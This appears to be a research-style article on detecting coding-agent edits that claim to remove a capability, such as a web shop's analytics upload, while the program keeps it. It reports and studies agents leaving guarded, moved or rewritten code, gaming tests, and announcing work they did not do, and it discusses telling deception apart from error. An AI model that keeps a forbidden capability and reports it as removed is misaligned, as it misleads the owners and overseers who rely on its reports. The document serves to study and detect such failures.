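# Detecting coding agent edits that keep a capability they were told to remove

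## What it means to remove a capability from a program

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code in a software repository. Developers use these agents to add features and fix bugs, and also to remove things, such as an obsolete option or a data feed that a new privacy policy forbids. A removal request is an instruction that a program should no longer have a stated capability. "Capability" here means something the program can do, such as sending user data to a server, not the skill of the AI model. An edit is a failed removal if the agent presents it as a removal but the program still has the capability, whatever the reason. How well automatic checks can catch failed removals depends on what has to be true of a program for a capability to count as gone.

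Suppose a small web shop has a function in `usage.py`, `upload_usage`, that sends four fields to an analytics company: the customer's number, the pages viewed, the time spent on each page and the contents of the basket. The checkout page calls this function after every order. The owner asks a coding agent to remove the upload of customer usage data. The agent deletes the function and the call at checkout, runs the shop's tests, which all pass, and reports that the upload is gone. In the same session, it also edits a routine in `diagnostics.py` that reports errors and loading times to the same company after each order. The routine now sends the four usage fields as well. The tests could not have caught this because they cover prices, baskets and payments, not the data the shop sends over the network.

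### Three readings of the request

On the narrowest reading, the text reading, the agent did what the owner asked. This reading requires only that the named code is gone. A reviewer can check this with a line diff, which lists the lines an edit adds and removes. A syntax tree is more stable because it represents code as nested functions, statements and expressions, so changes in spacing don't affect it. Either one would show that `upload_usage` and its call were removed.

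*To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests for this reading, called deletion-sensitive checks, which fail if the code to be removed is still there. The checks compare source lines without running the program, so they establish only facts about its text. Confirming that code is gone does not show that the program still works. In experiments on clearing obsolete code out of repositories, *RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the model Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version of the program still needed, then tested its work by checking that the method was absent. That test passed, but another test, which called the method, failed.

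The path reading is stricter and requires that no route through the program lead from an entry point, such as a customer placing an order, to the unwanted operation. The usual tool for checking this is a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) gives agents a small version of the task. In its sample program, `main()` and `a()` both call `b()`, but nothing calls `a()`, so the correct edit deletes `a()` and keeps `b()`.

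The shop is harder because card payments also need the network, so removing all network access would break them. The owner objects only to certain data reaching a certain destination. Program analysts call the place where the tracked data enters the program the source, and the operation it must not reach the sink. Here the source is the record of what customers did, and the sink is any transmission to the analytics company. After the agent's edit, a path through `diagnostics.py` still connects them, so on this reading the removal has failed.

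A claim that no path exists is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. A sound analysis never misses a behaviour that the program can show. *In Defense of Soundiness* describes its result as one that models all possible executions. A complete analysis raises no false reports. The lecture slides *Program Analysis* warn that analyses generally lack soundness, completeness or both, a limit that comes from the theory of computation. If an unsound tool finds no path, the owner therefore can't conclude that none exists.

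Most owners, though, want the data to stop leaving, whatever the program's text or graph looks like. This is the effect reading, which considers only the program's inputs and outputs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing DIFFER, a new tool for testing and validating transformed programs* (2024) describes a tool that applies this reading after debloating, the automatic removal of unneeded features from software. DIFFER runs the original and altered programs on the same inputs. If an input uses a feature that should have been removed, the outputs should differ, and matching outputs suggest that the feature is still there. The security firm tested 90 programs produced by ten debloating tools and found that 39 still had features the tools should have removed. The shop's program would fail the same test, because orders placed before and after the edit both send the four fields to the analytics company.

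The readings also differ in the opposite case, where the code is still present but cannot run. *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (2023) notes that one tool, RAZOR, writes a slimmed copy of the program into a new section of the file and leaves all the old code in place, in a section marked as non-executable. By the definition above, this removal succeeds, though it is untidy.

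Leftover code that *can* run keeps the capability in the program, even if nobody runs it for years. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the stockbroker stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it "present and callable" in its order router. In 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, intending to delete the old function at the same time. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August orders carrying the flag reached that server and triggered the old function, which sent millions of orders into the market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. For nine years the router's output had shown no sign of Power Peg, although tracing the code's paths would have revealed that it could still run. The effect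 reading therefore has to cover what the program does under every input and setting it might run with, which is much more than anyone can observe.

An agent could satisfy all three readings by deleting the whole shop, because none of them requires it to keep the rest of the program. In *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) count errors in both directions. False retention means keeping unneeded code, and false removal means cutting needed code. They measured both against hand-trimmed versions of 11 programs. Debloaters that decide from test runs removed up to 94% of the code that should have stayed, whereas those that analyse the code without running it often kept parts of every function that should have gone. Coding agents can also remove too much. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to repair features that broke a rule,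 and Claude Sonnet, working alone, removed the feature in 31 of 125 runs.

### Four ways a removal fails

An agent may leave the old code in place and put a condition in front of it. In the shop, `upload_usage` would remain but run only when some setting is on. Ebrahimi and colleagues call a patch Guard-and-Go if it keeps the code to be removed and adds a condition or bypass around it. They separate leftovers that still run for some inputs from leftovers that no input can reach. A setting also affects only the code that checks it. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in vLLM, a program for running language models. Developers turned on an option to stop logging users' requests but still found requests in the logs, because two logging statements elsewhere in the code did not check the option and recorded each incoming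 request in full.

The code may also be moved instead of deleted. If the same lines leave `usage.py` and reappear in another file, a check confined to the original function or class will miss them. But moving code is also ordinary development work. Of the 735 removals of logging code that Yuan and colleagues verified in the histories of real projects, 6 moved the logging elsewhere and 13 replaced it with some other output, such as a printed message or a callback. A detector that treated every relocation as a failed removal would wrongly flag developers who moved code on purpose.

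In the shop as first described, the agent wrote new code to do the old job, which is harder to spot. Programmers call the result a functional clone, meaning code that does the same work as other code but looks different. Deleting one copy of a behaviour doesn't remove it from the program if another copy still works. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found the same structure in *Building to the Test*, where agents were building a feature rather than removing one. They asked agents to build a reusable library for data tables and tested it through a demonstration page. In one run they disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed because the agent had written a second version of the behaviour into the page itself.

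Finally, the job can pass to something outside the program's own code, such as a library it depends on, a setting on the hosting platform, or another company's service. In 2020, the video-call firm Zoom learned that outside code was collecting data through its app, which it had not intended. Its chief executive, Yuan (2020), explained in *Zoom’s Use of Facebook’s SDK in iOS Client* that the company had added a Facebook component to let people log in with their Facebook accounts. The component also collected details of each user's device, including its model, carrier, time zone and advertising identifier. A search of Zoom's own code for a function that uploaded these details could well have found nothing. Zoom removed the component and rebuilt the login through the browser.

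| How the removal fails | In the web shop | Text is gone | No path reaches the operation | Effect no longer occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept behind a condition | `upload_usage` stays and runs when a setting is on | Violated | Violated if the setting can ever be on | Violated whenever the setting is on |
| Moved | The same lines now sit in `diagnostics.py` | Met in the old file, violated in the repository as a whole | Violated | Violated |
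| Rewritten elsewhere | `diagnostics.py` sends the same fields with new code | Met | Violated | Violated |
| Handed to a dependency, setting or outside service | An analytics library gathers the fields by itself | Met in the shop's own code | Violated, but visible only if the map includes the library or service | Violated |

The effect column is in principle the most dependable, but a violation shows only when somebody supplies the right input under the right settings, as Knight discovered.

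### Failed removals and motives

Suppose a reviewer finds the four fields in `diagnostics.py`. The agent may have restored them by mistake, because some other file expected them and it didn't connect them to the request. It may have kept the data flowing out of caution, in case a sales report needed it. Or it may have wanted the upload to continue while the owner believed it had stopped. The edit could be identical in all three cases.

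Coding agents often make mistakes that could leave a capability in place. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* found that models did best when the original naming was kept, which suggests that they may rely on names more than on behaviour. Such an agent could search for "usage" and miss a relevant routine called "diagnostics". In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moving an old system's rules to a new one transferred those the code stated outright but missed those that depended on optional parameters or on values loaded at startup. An agent also has some reason to keep old code as a precaution, since 115 of 1,400 cleanup runs in the RepoClean experiments of Yuan and colleagues broke a test file that had previously passed.

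Concealment requires more than creating a false impression. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that an agent deceives only if it misleads another while itself holding an accurate picture of the facts. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives the example of a system that trades on inside information or not depending on one coin toss, and admits to it or not depending on another. A quarter of the time the system trades and denies it, which looks like deceit, but the mechanism didn't select the denial for its effect on anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, add that distinguishing strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They suggest varying the model's situation and observing how its behaviour changes, which can't be done with a single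 edit alone.

An agent whose closing report announces a removal that did not happen has not necessarily lied. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, one agent scored 221 out of 222 on the tests and announced "standalone table primitives", although its work was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library directory. The announcement was false, but we cannot tell from the file or the announcement whether the agent knew this.

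A detector that examines code can find a failed removal, but it can't determine the agent's motive. A removal can fail without anyone hiding anything, as happened at Knight. Knowing that the removal failed is usually enough for the owner, because the customers' data leaves the shop whatever the agent intended.

### Measuring detection without direct evidence

Precision, recall and false positive rate measure how well a detector performs. For example, a detector might examine 1,000 edits, including 20 failed removals, and raise 50 alarms, of which 15 are correct. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 30%. Its recall, the share of failed removals that it catches, is 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean edits that it flags, is 35 out of 980, or about 3.6%. When failed removals are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be wrong even if it flags only a small share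 of clean edits.

No published study appears to have measured these figures for the web shop case, in which a coding agent is asked to remove a capability and its edit leaves the capability in place, so the evidence has to come from related research. Experiments in which models delete code involve the right actor and task, but the result is mostly judged by its text. Trials of program analysers on known security flaws measure how often the tools find a path from source to sink, in code where nobody had claimed to remove that path. Research on equivalence checking, which means deciding whether two pieces of code give the same results on all inputs, is relevant to rewritten copies. However, the tool is given both pieces, whereas the shop's owner does not know that the second one exists. Debloating studies address exactly the owner's question, but for programs cut down by specialised tools rather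 than by agents. Records of agents in everyday use contain realistic edits, usually without an agreed answer as to which of them were failed removals.

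## What theory says a detector can and cannot decide

The main mathematical limit on detection, which will hold however good the tools become, is Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Gordon Rice in 1951. It concerns what programs do rather than how their text reads. If some programs show a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can sort every program correctly into one group or the other. Sending the four usage fields to the analytics company is such a behaviour, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether the capability is gone.

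No detector can decide correctly, for every possible version of the web shop, whether it uploads the four fields. A shop could run any program that never contacts the analytics company, then upload the fields once that program finishes. The upload happens only if the program stops, so a perfect detector of uploads could also determine whether any given program stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for every program.

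The theorem still allows some checks. A text search can always determine whether the name `upload_usage` occurs in the repository. Many individual programs are also easy to judge, such as a ten-line script with a single network call. A failed removal is easier to prove than a successful one, because a single run can prove failure, while proving success requires an argument that covers all runs. If the shop can still upload, someone who keeps trying inputs and gives each one more and more time will eventually see it happen, but if it can't, the search never ends.

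Toolmakers therefore have to choose which errors to accept. A sound detector treats every upload path as working unless it can rule that out, so it flags some shops that never upload anything. A complete one might report only the uploads it has observed, so it would miss any upload path that nobody triggered.

### Labelling data

The classic way to err towards false alarms is to label data and restrict where each label may go. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes a model with five parts: objects that store information, such as variables and files; processes that move it; security classes, which serve as the labels; an operator, ⊕, that gives the class of combined data; and a relation, →, that lists the permitted flows. In one version, a class is a set of properties. Denning's example is a system of medical, financial and criminal records, where information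 may enter an object only if the object's class includes all of the information's properties.

The shop could use the properties "usage", "payment" and "diagnostic". Its own database would have all three, but the connection to the analytics company would have only "diagnostic". The rules would then allow the shop to send the company a loading time. The agent's edit, however, puts loading times and basket contents into one message, whose class is {diagnostic} ⊕ {usage} = {diagnostic, usage}. The rules forbid this message because the connection lacks "usage".

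The classes form a lattice, meaning that any two classes have a unique lowest class that both may flow into and a unique highest class that may flow into both. Denning derived this structure by requiring the rules to be consistent. For instance, if data may go from a to b and from b to c, the rules must also let it go from a to c, or a program could do in two steps what it may not do in one. This reduces the work of checking, because a sequence of steps is secure whenever each step is.

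Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, turned the model into rules that a compiler can apply before the program runs. For an assignment y := f(x₁, …, xₘ), the compiler checks that the combined class of x₁, …, xₘ may flow into the class of y, written x₁ ⊕ … ⊕ xₘ → y. It checks output the same way. For an `if` or a `while`, it checks that the class of the condition may flow into the class of every variable that the branches change. Denning and Denning proved that every program that passes these checks is secure.

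The compiler also rejects some secure programs. One of Denning and Denning's examples is `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`, where z is not allowed to flow to y. The assignment can never run, but the compiler rejects the program because the assignment is in its text. Denning and Denning accepted this loss of precision because an exact test would require solving the halting problem. In the shop, the same rules would flag an old upload behind a condition that can never hold. They also require someone to declare a security class for every variable, which few owners of ordinary software will have done.

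### Comparing two runs

Labels describe how data moves through code. Noninterference, a condition from computer security, describes what an outsider can observe. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for a system that receives commands from its users. Let w be a sequence of commands and ⟦w⟧ᵤ what user u sees after it. Let p(w) be the same sequence without the commands in some set A. The commands in A do not interfere with u if, for every w,

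⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦p(w)⟧ᵤ

In other words, u sees exactly what u would have seen if nobody had ever given those commands. Later work mostly compares two runs that differ only in their confidential input, the form that Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, use. For the shop, let u stand for the four usage fields, r for everything else that goes into a run, and A(r, u) for what the analytics company receives. The owner's request then becomes:

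A(r, u) = A(r, u′) for every r, u and u′

The agent's edit is easy to test by hand with two runs that share the same r, an order with a loading time of 0.8 seconds and no errors. In the first run, u describes customer 17, who spent 40 seconds on the tea page and has green tea in the basket. In the second, u′ describes customer 52, who spent 20 seconds on the coffee page and has coffee in the basket. After the edit, the company receives "0.8 seconds, no errors" in both runs, followed by that customer's details. The messages differ, so the removal has failed. If the agent had only deleted `upload_usage` and its call, both messages would have ended after "no errors".

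The condition isn't defined in terms of functions or files, so moving or rewriting the upload doesn't change whether it holds. But it depends on a complete account of what the company can observe. If a component in the customer's browser sends the fields directly, A has to include that traffic too. Sabelfeld and Myers make the general point that whether a system protects confidential information depends on the model of what others can see.

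The condition can also be stricter than the owner wants. The example held the loading time at 0.8 seconds, but in a real shop a fuller basket may load more slowly, and then even the clean deletion would violate noninterference. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the same difficulty with password checks, whose result has to depend on the secret password. Researchers call deliberately releasing such information declassification, and someone has to specify which releases are acceptable.

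### Explicit and implicit flows

Information can reach the company without the program copying it. Consider this five-line program:

```
note = basket
size = "small"
if len(basket) > 10:
    size = "large"
send_report(note, size)
```

The first line copies the basket into `note` and the last line sends it, which is an explicit flow. The variable `size` holds one of two fixed words, but a recipient who reads "large" learns that the basket contains more than ten items. This is an implicit flow, because the basket influences `size` through the decision on the third line. "Small" is also informative, even though the fourth line doesn't run in that case.

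A tool that follows data while the program runs has trouble with the "small" case, because no assignment happens that it could label. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that finding every such flow requires considering paths the run did not take, which is not feasible at run time. An analysis of the program's text can examine both branches. It keeps a label for the current position in the program, and this label becomes "usage" inside a branch that depends on the basket. The analysis then reports an error if the branch changes any variable that the company may see.

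In a Guard-and-Go patch, the setting decides whether the old upload runs, but the upload still copies the four fields, so the flow is explicit despite the condition. The edited `diagnostics.py` also copies them. A detector that follows only explicit flows can therefore find both in principle, though taint tools may make errors in practice. Implicit flows matter when the code uses the fields to choose a value, such as "large", and sends that value to the company.

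Tracking implicit flows causes false alarms because the rule assumes that any change inside a branch reveals something. If the second line of the program also set `size` to "large", `size` would reveal nothing about the basket, but the analysis would still flag it. Crashes cause far more false alarms. Almost any line in an ordinary program might fail, for example by using an object that doesn't exist, and a crash inside a branch can reveal which branch the program took, so the tool has to raise an alarm wherever it cannot prove that a crash is impossible.

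In *Implicit Flows*, King, Hicks and colleagues (2008) measured how often alarms about implicit flows are false. They ran an analyser called JLift on six pieces of Java security code, three for logging in and three for cryptography, and checked its alarms by hand. Of 887 alarms, 870 came from implicit flows, and 725 of those were false, meaning that the reported path could not occur in a real run. Errors that Java doesn't require programmers to handle, such as missing objects and out-of-range array positions, accounted for 757 alarms, of which 706 were false. Ordinary conditions like the one in the five-line program had a much lower share of false alarms, 14 out of 46.

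Ignoring implicit flows would have removed every false alarm, because all 17 reports of explicit flows were correct, but it would also have missed 145 of the 162 genuine leaks. But most of the genuine implicit leaks were technical. In one, the size of the encrypted output depended on the size of the input. King and colleagues chose code in which they expected implicit leaks, so implicit flows probably account for a smaller share of genuine leaks in a web shop. They recommend that tools list explicit flows first, then implicit flows from ordinary conditions, and those from possible crashes last.

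Another response is to measure how much information gets out. McCamant and Ernst (2008), in *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity*, calculate an upper limit in bits that includes implicit flows. A choice between "small" and "large" reveals at most one bit, whereas a customer number and a list of pages reveal many, so an owner could tolerate the first and reject the second. But the limit applies only to runs the tool has observed, so it would not include an upload that no test triggers.

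### Two conditions for a removal

Like the three readings of the request, noninterference alone would accept an edit that deleted the whole shop, so a definition of removal needs a second condition to protect the rest. Let P be the old program, Q the new one, and x any input together with the settings under which the program runs. Let keep(…) pick out the behaviour that lies outside the capability. The removal succeeds if both of these hold:

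1. **Preservation:** keep(Q(x)) = keep(P(x)) for every x.
2. **Absence:** Q never produces the forbidden effect, whatever x is.

An edit that changes nothing satisfies preservation but fails absence, while deleting the shop does the reverse. Preservation compares the new program with the old one. Absence concerns only the new program, although for the shop it may mean comparing two runs of that program, as above. Both conditions are claims about behaviour on all inputs, so no algorithm can decide either one for every program, though a single counterexample is enough to refute either.

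The agent's edit fails absence. Whether it also fails preservation depends on what "keep" covers. If the owner wants the diagnostic messages to stay exactly as they were, the edit fails preservation because it adds four fields, which comparing messages from before and after the edit would reveal. If "keep" covers only the errors and loading times in those messages, the edit passes preservation.

The code cannot settle where this boundary lies, because it shows what the program does and not which parts the owner wants. "Remove the upload of customer usage data" fits at least four boundaries, and they lead to different verdicts on the same edits:

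| What the owner means | Only `upload_usage` and its call deleted | Agent's edit, with the fields added to `diagnostics.py` |
|---|---|---|
| The separate upload at checkout stops | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The company no longer receives the four fields | Succeeds | Fails |
| Nothing the company receives depends on the four fields | Fails if loading times vary with the basket | Fails |
| The company receives nothing at all | Fails | Fails |

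The agent is poorly placed to draw the boundary for its own edit. If it regards the four fields as diagnostic data, it can honestly report that both conditions hold. The person who made the request has to set the boundary, preferably before the edit, so that the result cannot influence it. Goguen and Meseguer describe a similar order of work: find out what the people using a system need, express that formally, model the system, and then verify the model. They note that only the last step is purely mathematical.

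### Programs that behave differently when tested

A capability may appear to be gone in the owner's tests but still work under other conditions. Research on software doping deals with this problem. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) describes doped software as containing hidden functions that a manufacturer deliberately included to benefit some party against the interest of the user or society. Its examples include printers that refuse other brands' ink and diesel cars that cleaned their exhaust properly only under test conditions.

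Their formal definitions leave intention out, because it is so hard to establish. An update that disabled iPhones after unofficial repairs looked deliberate at first but turned out to be a fault. The definitions compare a program with itself instead. Let S(p)(i) be the output of program S with parameters p and input i. The program is clean if

S(p)(i) = S(p′)(i)

for all parameters p and p′ that matter and every standard input i. For a printer, the parameter is the cartridge and the input is the document. If two compatible cartridges give different results, the printer is doped.

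The diesel cars pass this test if the standard inputs are the laboratory conditions, since they behaved well there. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore add a stronger condition. A program is robustly clean if inputs close to a standard input also give outputs close to the standard output:

if d(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ, then d(S(p)(i), S(p′)(i′)) ≤ κₒ

Here d measures distance, and the two κ values set the largest distances that count as close. In the toy engine example, the throttle runs up to 2, and the test covers values up to 1. The honest controller emits half the throttle value, so emissions rise from 0.5 at throttle 1 to 1 at throttle 2. The cheating controller emits the same amount within the test range but half the square of the throttle value beyond it, which gives 2 at throttle 2. With κₒ set at 1, the honest controller's increase of 0.5 is acceptable, but the cheating controller's increase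 of 1.5 is not.

In the shop example, the parameters would be settings and the inputs would be orders. If the old upload still runs under one setting but not another, the outputs differ and the program is not clean. If the program is clean and sends nothing forbidden for any standard order under one setting, it also sends nothing forbidden for those orders under any other setting that matters. But being clean does not by itself show that the capability was removed. The agent's edited `diagnostics.py` passes because it sends the four fields under every setting.

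Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues (2018) point out in *Facets of Software Doping* that device owners usually have no control over the software on their devices. Comparing a program with itself suits these owners because it needs no trusted reference version. The shop's owner is better placed because they have both the old program and the new one.

Someone still has to supply the standard inputs, distance measures and tolerances. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) treats the standard behaviour, distances and thresholds as part of a contract between manufacturer and user. It attributes the diesel scandal largely to regulators' reliance on a single, precisely defined test, which software could easily recognise. Distance is also harder to define for messages than for emissions. Leaking a customer number in a diagnostic report adds only a few characters, so a measure that counts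 changed characters would rate a serious leak as a small deviation.

Checking these conditions automatically has worked on very small models. D'Argenio and colleagues used a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, on an engine controller of a few lines. Checking a coarse version took less than two seconds. Checking a finer version of the cheating controller, with 175,944 transitions between states, took about 100 seconds. The tool could not handle their formulas directly, so they had to rewrite them by hand. They acknowledge that the method's complexity seriously limits where it can be applied.

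## Experiments in which models are asked to delete code

Experiments on real repositories use a simpler standard than the two conditions for a removal. Researchers take a developer's past change, give a model the same starting code, and count how many of the developer's deletions the model repeats. They can score every edit this way without defining the forbidden effect. But the score measures agreement with one developer's deletions, which may not show whether the program still has the capability.

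### Deletions in ordinary bug fixes

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task has a problem report, a developer's patch that solved the problem, and tests that check whether a new patch also solves it. In 377 of the tasks, the developer's patch deletes at least one line of code outside the tests. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared developers' patches with those that five models submitted in 2025, all using the same agent software.

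Their main measure is deletion recall. If G is the set of lines the developer deleted and M is the set the model deleted, then

deletion recall = |G ∩ M| / |G|

A line counts only if the model deletes it at the same place in the same file. The measure ignores lines that the developer moved within a function, class or module. If a developer at the web shop had deleted the ten lines of `upload_usage` and the two lines that call it, an agent that deleted only the call would score 2/12, or 17%.

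All five models solved 197 of the tasks that involve deletion. On these, average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi-K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, so patches that passed every test still kept on average about a third of the code the developer had deleted. Median recall was 100% for every model, so at least half of each model's patches made all the developer's deletions, while the rest had an average recall below 50%. Recall was lower on long deletions. When every deleted line counts equally, instead of every task, recall was only 44.6% to 51.6%.

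The models edited the file containing the deletion for more than 92% of the lines, and the right function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%. In many cases they edited nearby code but left the code they should have deleted, so failing to find the right file explains little of their failure to delete it.

To see what the models wrote instead, Ebrahimi and colleagues had a language model sort 2,358 patches into three groups. The model had to quote lines from the patches to support each label, and the researchers discarded any label whose quoted lines did not exist. About half the patches deleted or replaced most of the code that the developer had removed. Another fifth solved the problem somewhere else. The remaining 684 were Guard-and-Go patches. Of the 1,703 patches that passed the tests, 494 (29.0%) were Guard-and-Go. The tests accepted 72.2% of all Guard-and-Go patches, compared with 85.2%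 of those that deleted or replaced the code, so the tests offered only weak protection against leftover code.

The leftover code usually still ran. The researchers sorted 550 of the Guard-and-Go patches into ten structural forms. The most common form, with 221 patches, handled the reported problem separately and left the old code as the default for every other input. Only 10 patches made the old code unreachable for all inputs. Guard-and-Go also tends to make programs longer. Among passing Guard-and-Go patches, 61.1% were larger than the developer's own patch.

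The 29.0% is not a rate of failed removals, because none of these tasks asks for a deletion and a bug may have several good fixes. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that a retained line can belong to a valid alternative repair, and they treat the developer's patch as a reference, not as the only correct answer. If a program crashes on empty files, adding a check for them and keeping the rest of the code may be the right fix. The web shop's owner, however, asked for the upload to be removed, so leaving it as the default for most orders would be a failure however well the shop worked.

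### Adding a test for leftover code

To test whether these patches would have passed if the tests had required removal, Ebrahimi and colleagues looked at tasks in which deletions make up at least a quarter of the developer's changes. They found 63 with a substantial deletion, but the existing tests covered that deletion in only 24. For the other 39, they tried to write a check that would detect the deletion, and they kept the 34 tasks where the check failed on the original code and passed on the developer's version.

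Four newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then attempted each task once. Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, and 57 (41.9%) also passed the new check. The other 29 patches that passed the original tests still contained the code the models had been asked to delete. Adding the new check lowered each model's pass rate by between 17.6 and 23.5 percentage points.

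The one-in-three figure is probably too high for deletion-heavy tasks in general, because all 34 tasks come from the group in which the existing tests did not cover the deletion. It also doesn't measure how many leftovers ordinary tests catch, which would depend on how many of the 50 rejected patches also kept the code. The experiment establishes that a passing test suite is little evidence of removal unless somebody wrote a test for it, and nobody had done so for most of these deletions.

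The new check also makes errors because it reads only source text. It would fail the agent in the example above that deleted the call to `upload_usage` but left the function, even if nothing else in the shop could run that function. It would also fail an agent that put the call behind a setting. The owner would care a great deal about the difference between these two edits, but the check gives both the same result.

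*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents move whole repositories to a different set of underlying technologies, addresses the same weakness in tests. An agent can keep or copy the original implementation and still pass every test of behaviour. The benchmark therefore starts with a separate audit to check that the new technology has really replaced the old code. A submission that fails any part of the audit is rejected, whatever its test results. Of the two conditions for a removal, the audit checks absence and the tests check preservation.

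### Tasks that require only deletion

Bug fixes mix deletion with other changes, so a model might leave code behind because it was also working on those changes. To rule this out, Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a benchmark of 200 tasks that require only deletion. The model receives one complete file and a short request, typically eight words long, and must return the edited file. The researchers started from 79,074 real edits to Python and JavaScript files that deleted lines and added none, and chose the hardest based on file length, the number of lines deleted and the number of separate places they were deleted from. A typical task requires removing 34 lines from four places in a file of about 1,550 lines.

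A conventional program scores the results without using a language model. It divides the developer's edit into pieces and ties each to its position in the original file, so deleting one copy of a repeated line doesn't count as deleting another. To pass, a model must remove every piece and leave executable code that matches the developer's version. Commenting the code out or disabling it counts as leaving it in. Changes to spacing or ordinary comments don't affect the score.

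This is a strict test. A model that deleted a function and wrote a new one in the same file to do the same job would fail, because the rest of the file would no longer match the correct answer. But the strictness depends on having that answer, and an owner who had it would not need the agent. A task that covers one file also can't show whether the same behaviour survives in another file.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the twelve models, completing 79.0% of tasks correctly, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 74.0%. Qwen3-30B did worst, with 18.0%. The tasks are the hardest of a large pool, so these figures don't measure how often the models succeed at everyday deletions. In 69.8% of failures across all models, the model left in place some of the code it was told to delete. In the rest, it removed all of that code but damaged something else. GPT-5.6 Sol made the second mistake more often, on 32 tasks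 compared with 20 where it left code behind.

The researchers then gave five of the models increasing amounts of help. At the second level, the prompt required complete removal and prohibited guards, disabled branches, fallbacks, replacement code and other workarounds. At the third level, the prompt also named the relevant functions or regions, and at the fourth it marked the exact lines to delete. The table shows the share of tasks each model got right.

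| Model | Request only | Workarounds forbidden | Region named | Exact lines given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (173 tasks) | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% |

Forbidding workarounds changed success rates by at most 2.5 points in either direction, and models left code behind about as often as before. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did so in 14.5% of tasks without the prohibition and 15.6% with it. Adding "and don't just disable it" to a removal request is therefore unlikely to help much. Only giving models the exact lines to delete helped all of them, raising success by between 6.5 and 31.5 points. Owners can rarely do this in practice, because finding all the lines is most of the work of removing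 a capability. Even with the exact lines, Qwen3-235B left code behind in 17.5% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5%, mostly by changing too much.

The benchmark warrants some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models tested, also drafted the requests, and because the tasks come from popular repositories whose later versions may have been in the models' training data.

The same team also trained a small in-house model with 7 billion parameters twice in the same way, the second time adding 12,821 deletion examples, about 0.7% of the training text. With these examples, the share of CanItDelete tasks with leftover code fell from 80.4% to 66.5%, and success rose from 6.5% to 13.7%. The share of tasks in which the model deleted too much rose from 10.6% to 16.8%, which offset about half of the drop in leftovers. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 25.4% to 30.7%. A result from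 one small model is weak evidence, but it suggests that models leave code behind partly because they have seen few examples of deletion.

### Old code put back into repositories

RepoClean, the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, covers whole repositories and newer models. Its 200 tasks come from 34 Python projects. For each task, the researchers took code that developers had deleted in the past, inserted it into the current version, and kept the result if this made at least one previously passing test file fail. The correct answer is known exactly because deleting the inserted code restores the current version. On average, the agent must remove 257 lines from about 16 files. The agents had an hour and no access to the project's history or the tests that would decide the outcome.

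The benchmark reports three figures. A task counts as resolved if all the test files pass at the end. Recovery gives partial credit. Let F be the test files that fail before the agent starts and A the test files that pass when it has finished. Then

recovery = |F ∩ A| / |F|, or 0 if the agent broke any test file that passed before

Coverage is deletion recall under another name. With G for the lines in the correct answer and D for the lines the agent deleted,

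coverage = |G ∩ D| / |G|

GPT-6 Astra did best, with 23.0% of tasks resolved, average recovery of 73.2% and average coverage of 76.2%. Five of the other six models resolved between 9.5% and 21.5%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B resolved 1.0%. Some runs failed despite high coverage, as 12.4% of the 1,201 unresolved runs had deleted at least nine tenths of the lines they should have.

Some unresolved runs ran out of time, including about 97 of the 157 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Nobody would mistake these unfinished jobs for removals. GPT-6 Astra's unresolved runs are more worrying for an owner, because the agent submitted its work in all 154.

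In 40 of the tasks, Yuan and colleagues replaced the request to remove obsolete code with a general one, telling the agent that the repository was not working correctly and should be fixed. They kept the code and the time limit the same.

| Model | Request | Resolved | Recovery | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Clean up old code | 15.0% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Fix the repository | 15.0% | 60.2% | 37.2% |
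| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Clean up old code | 20.0% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Fix the repository | 10.0% | 68.9% | 32.7% |
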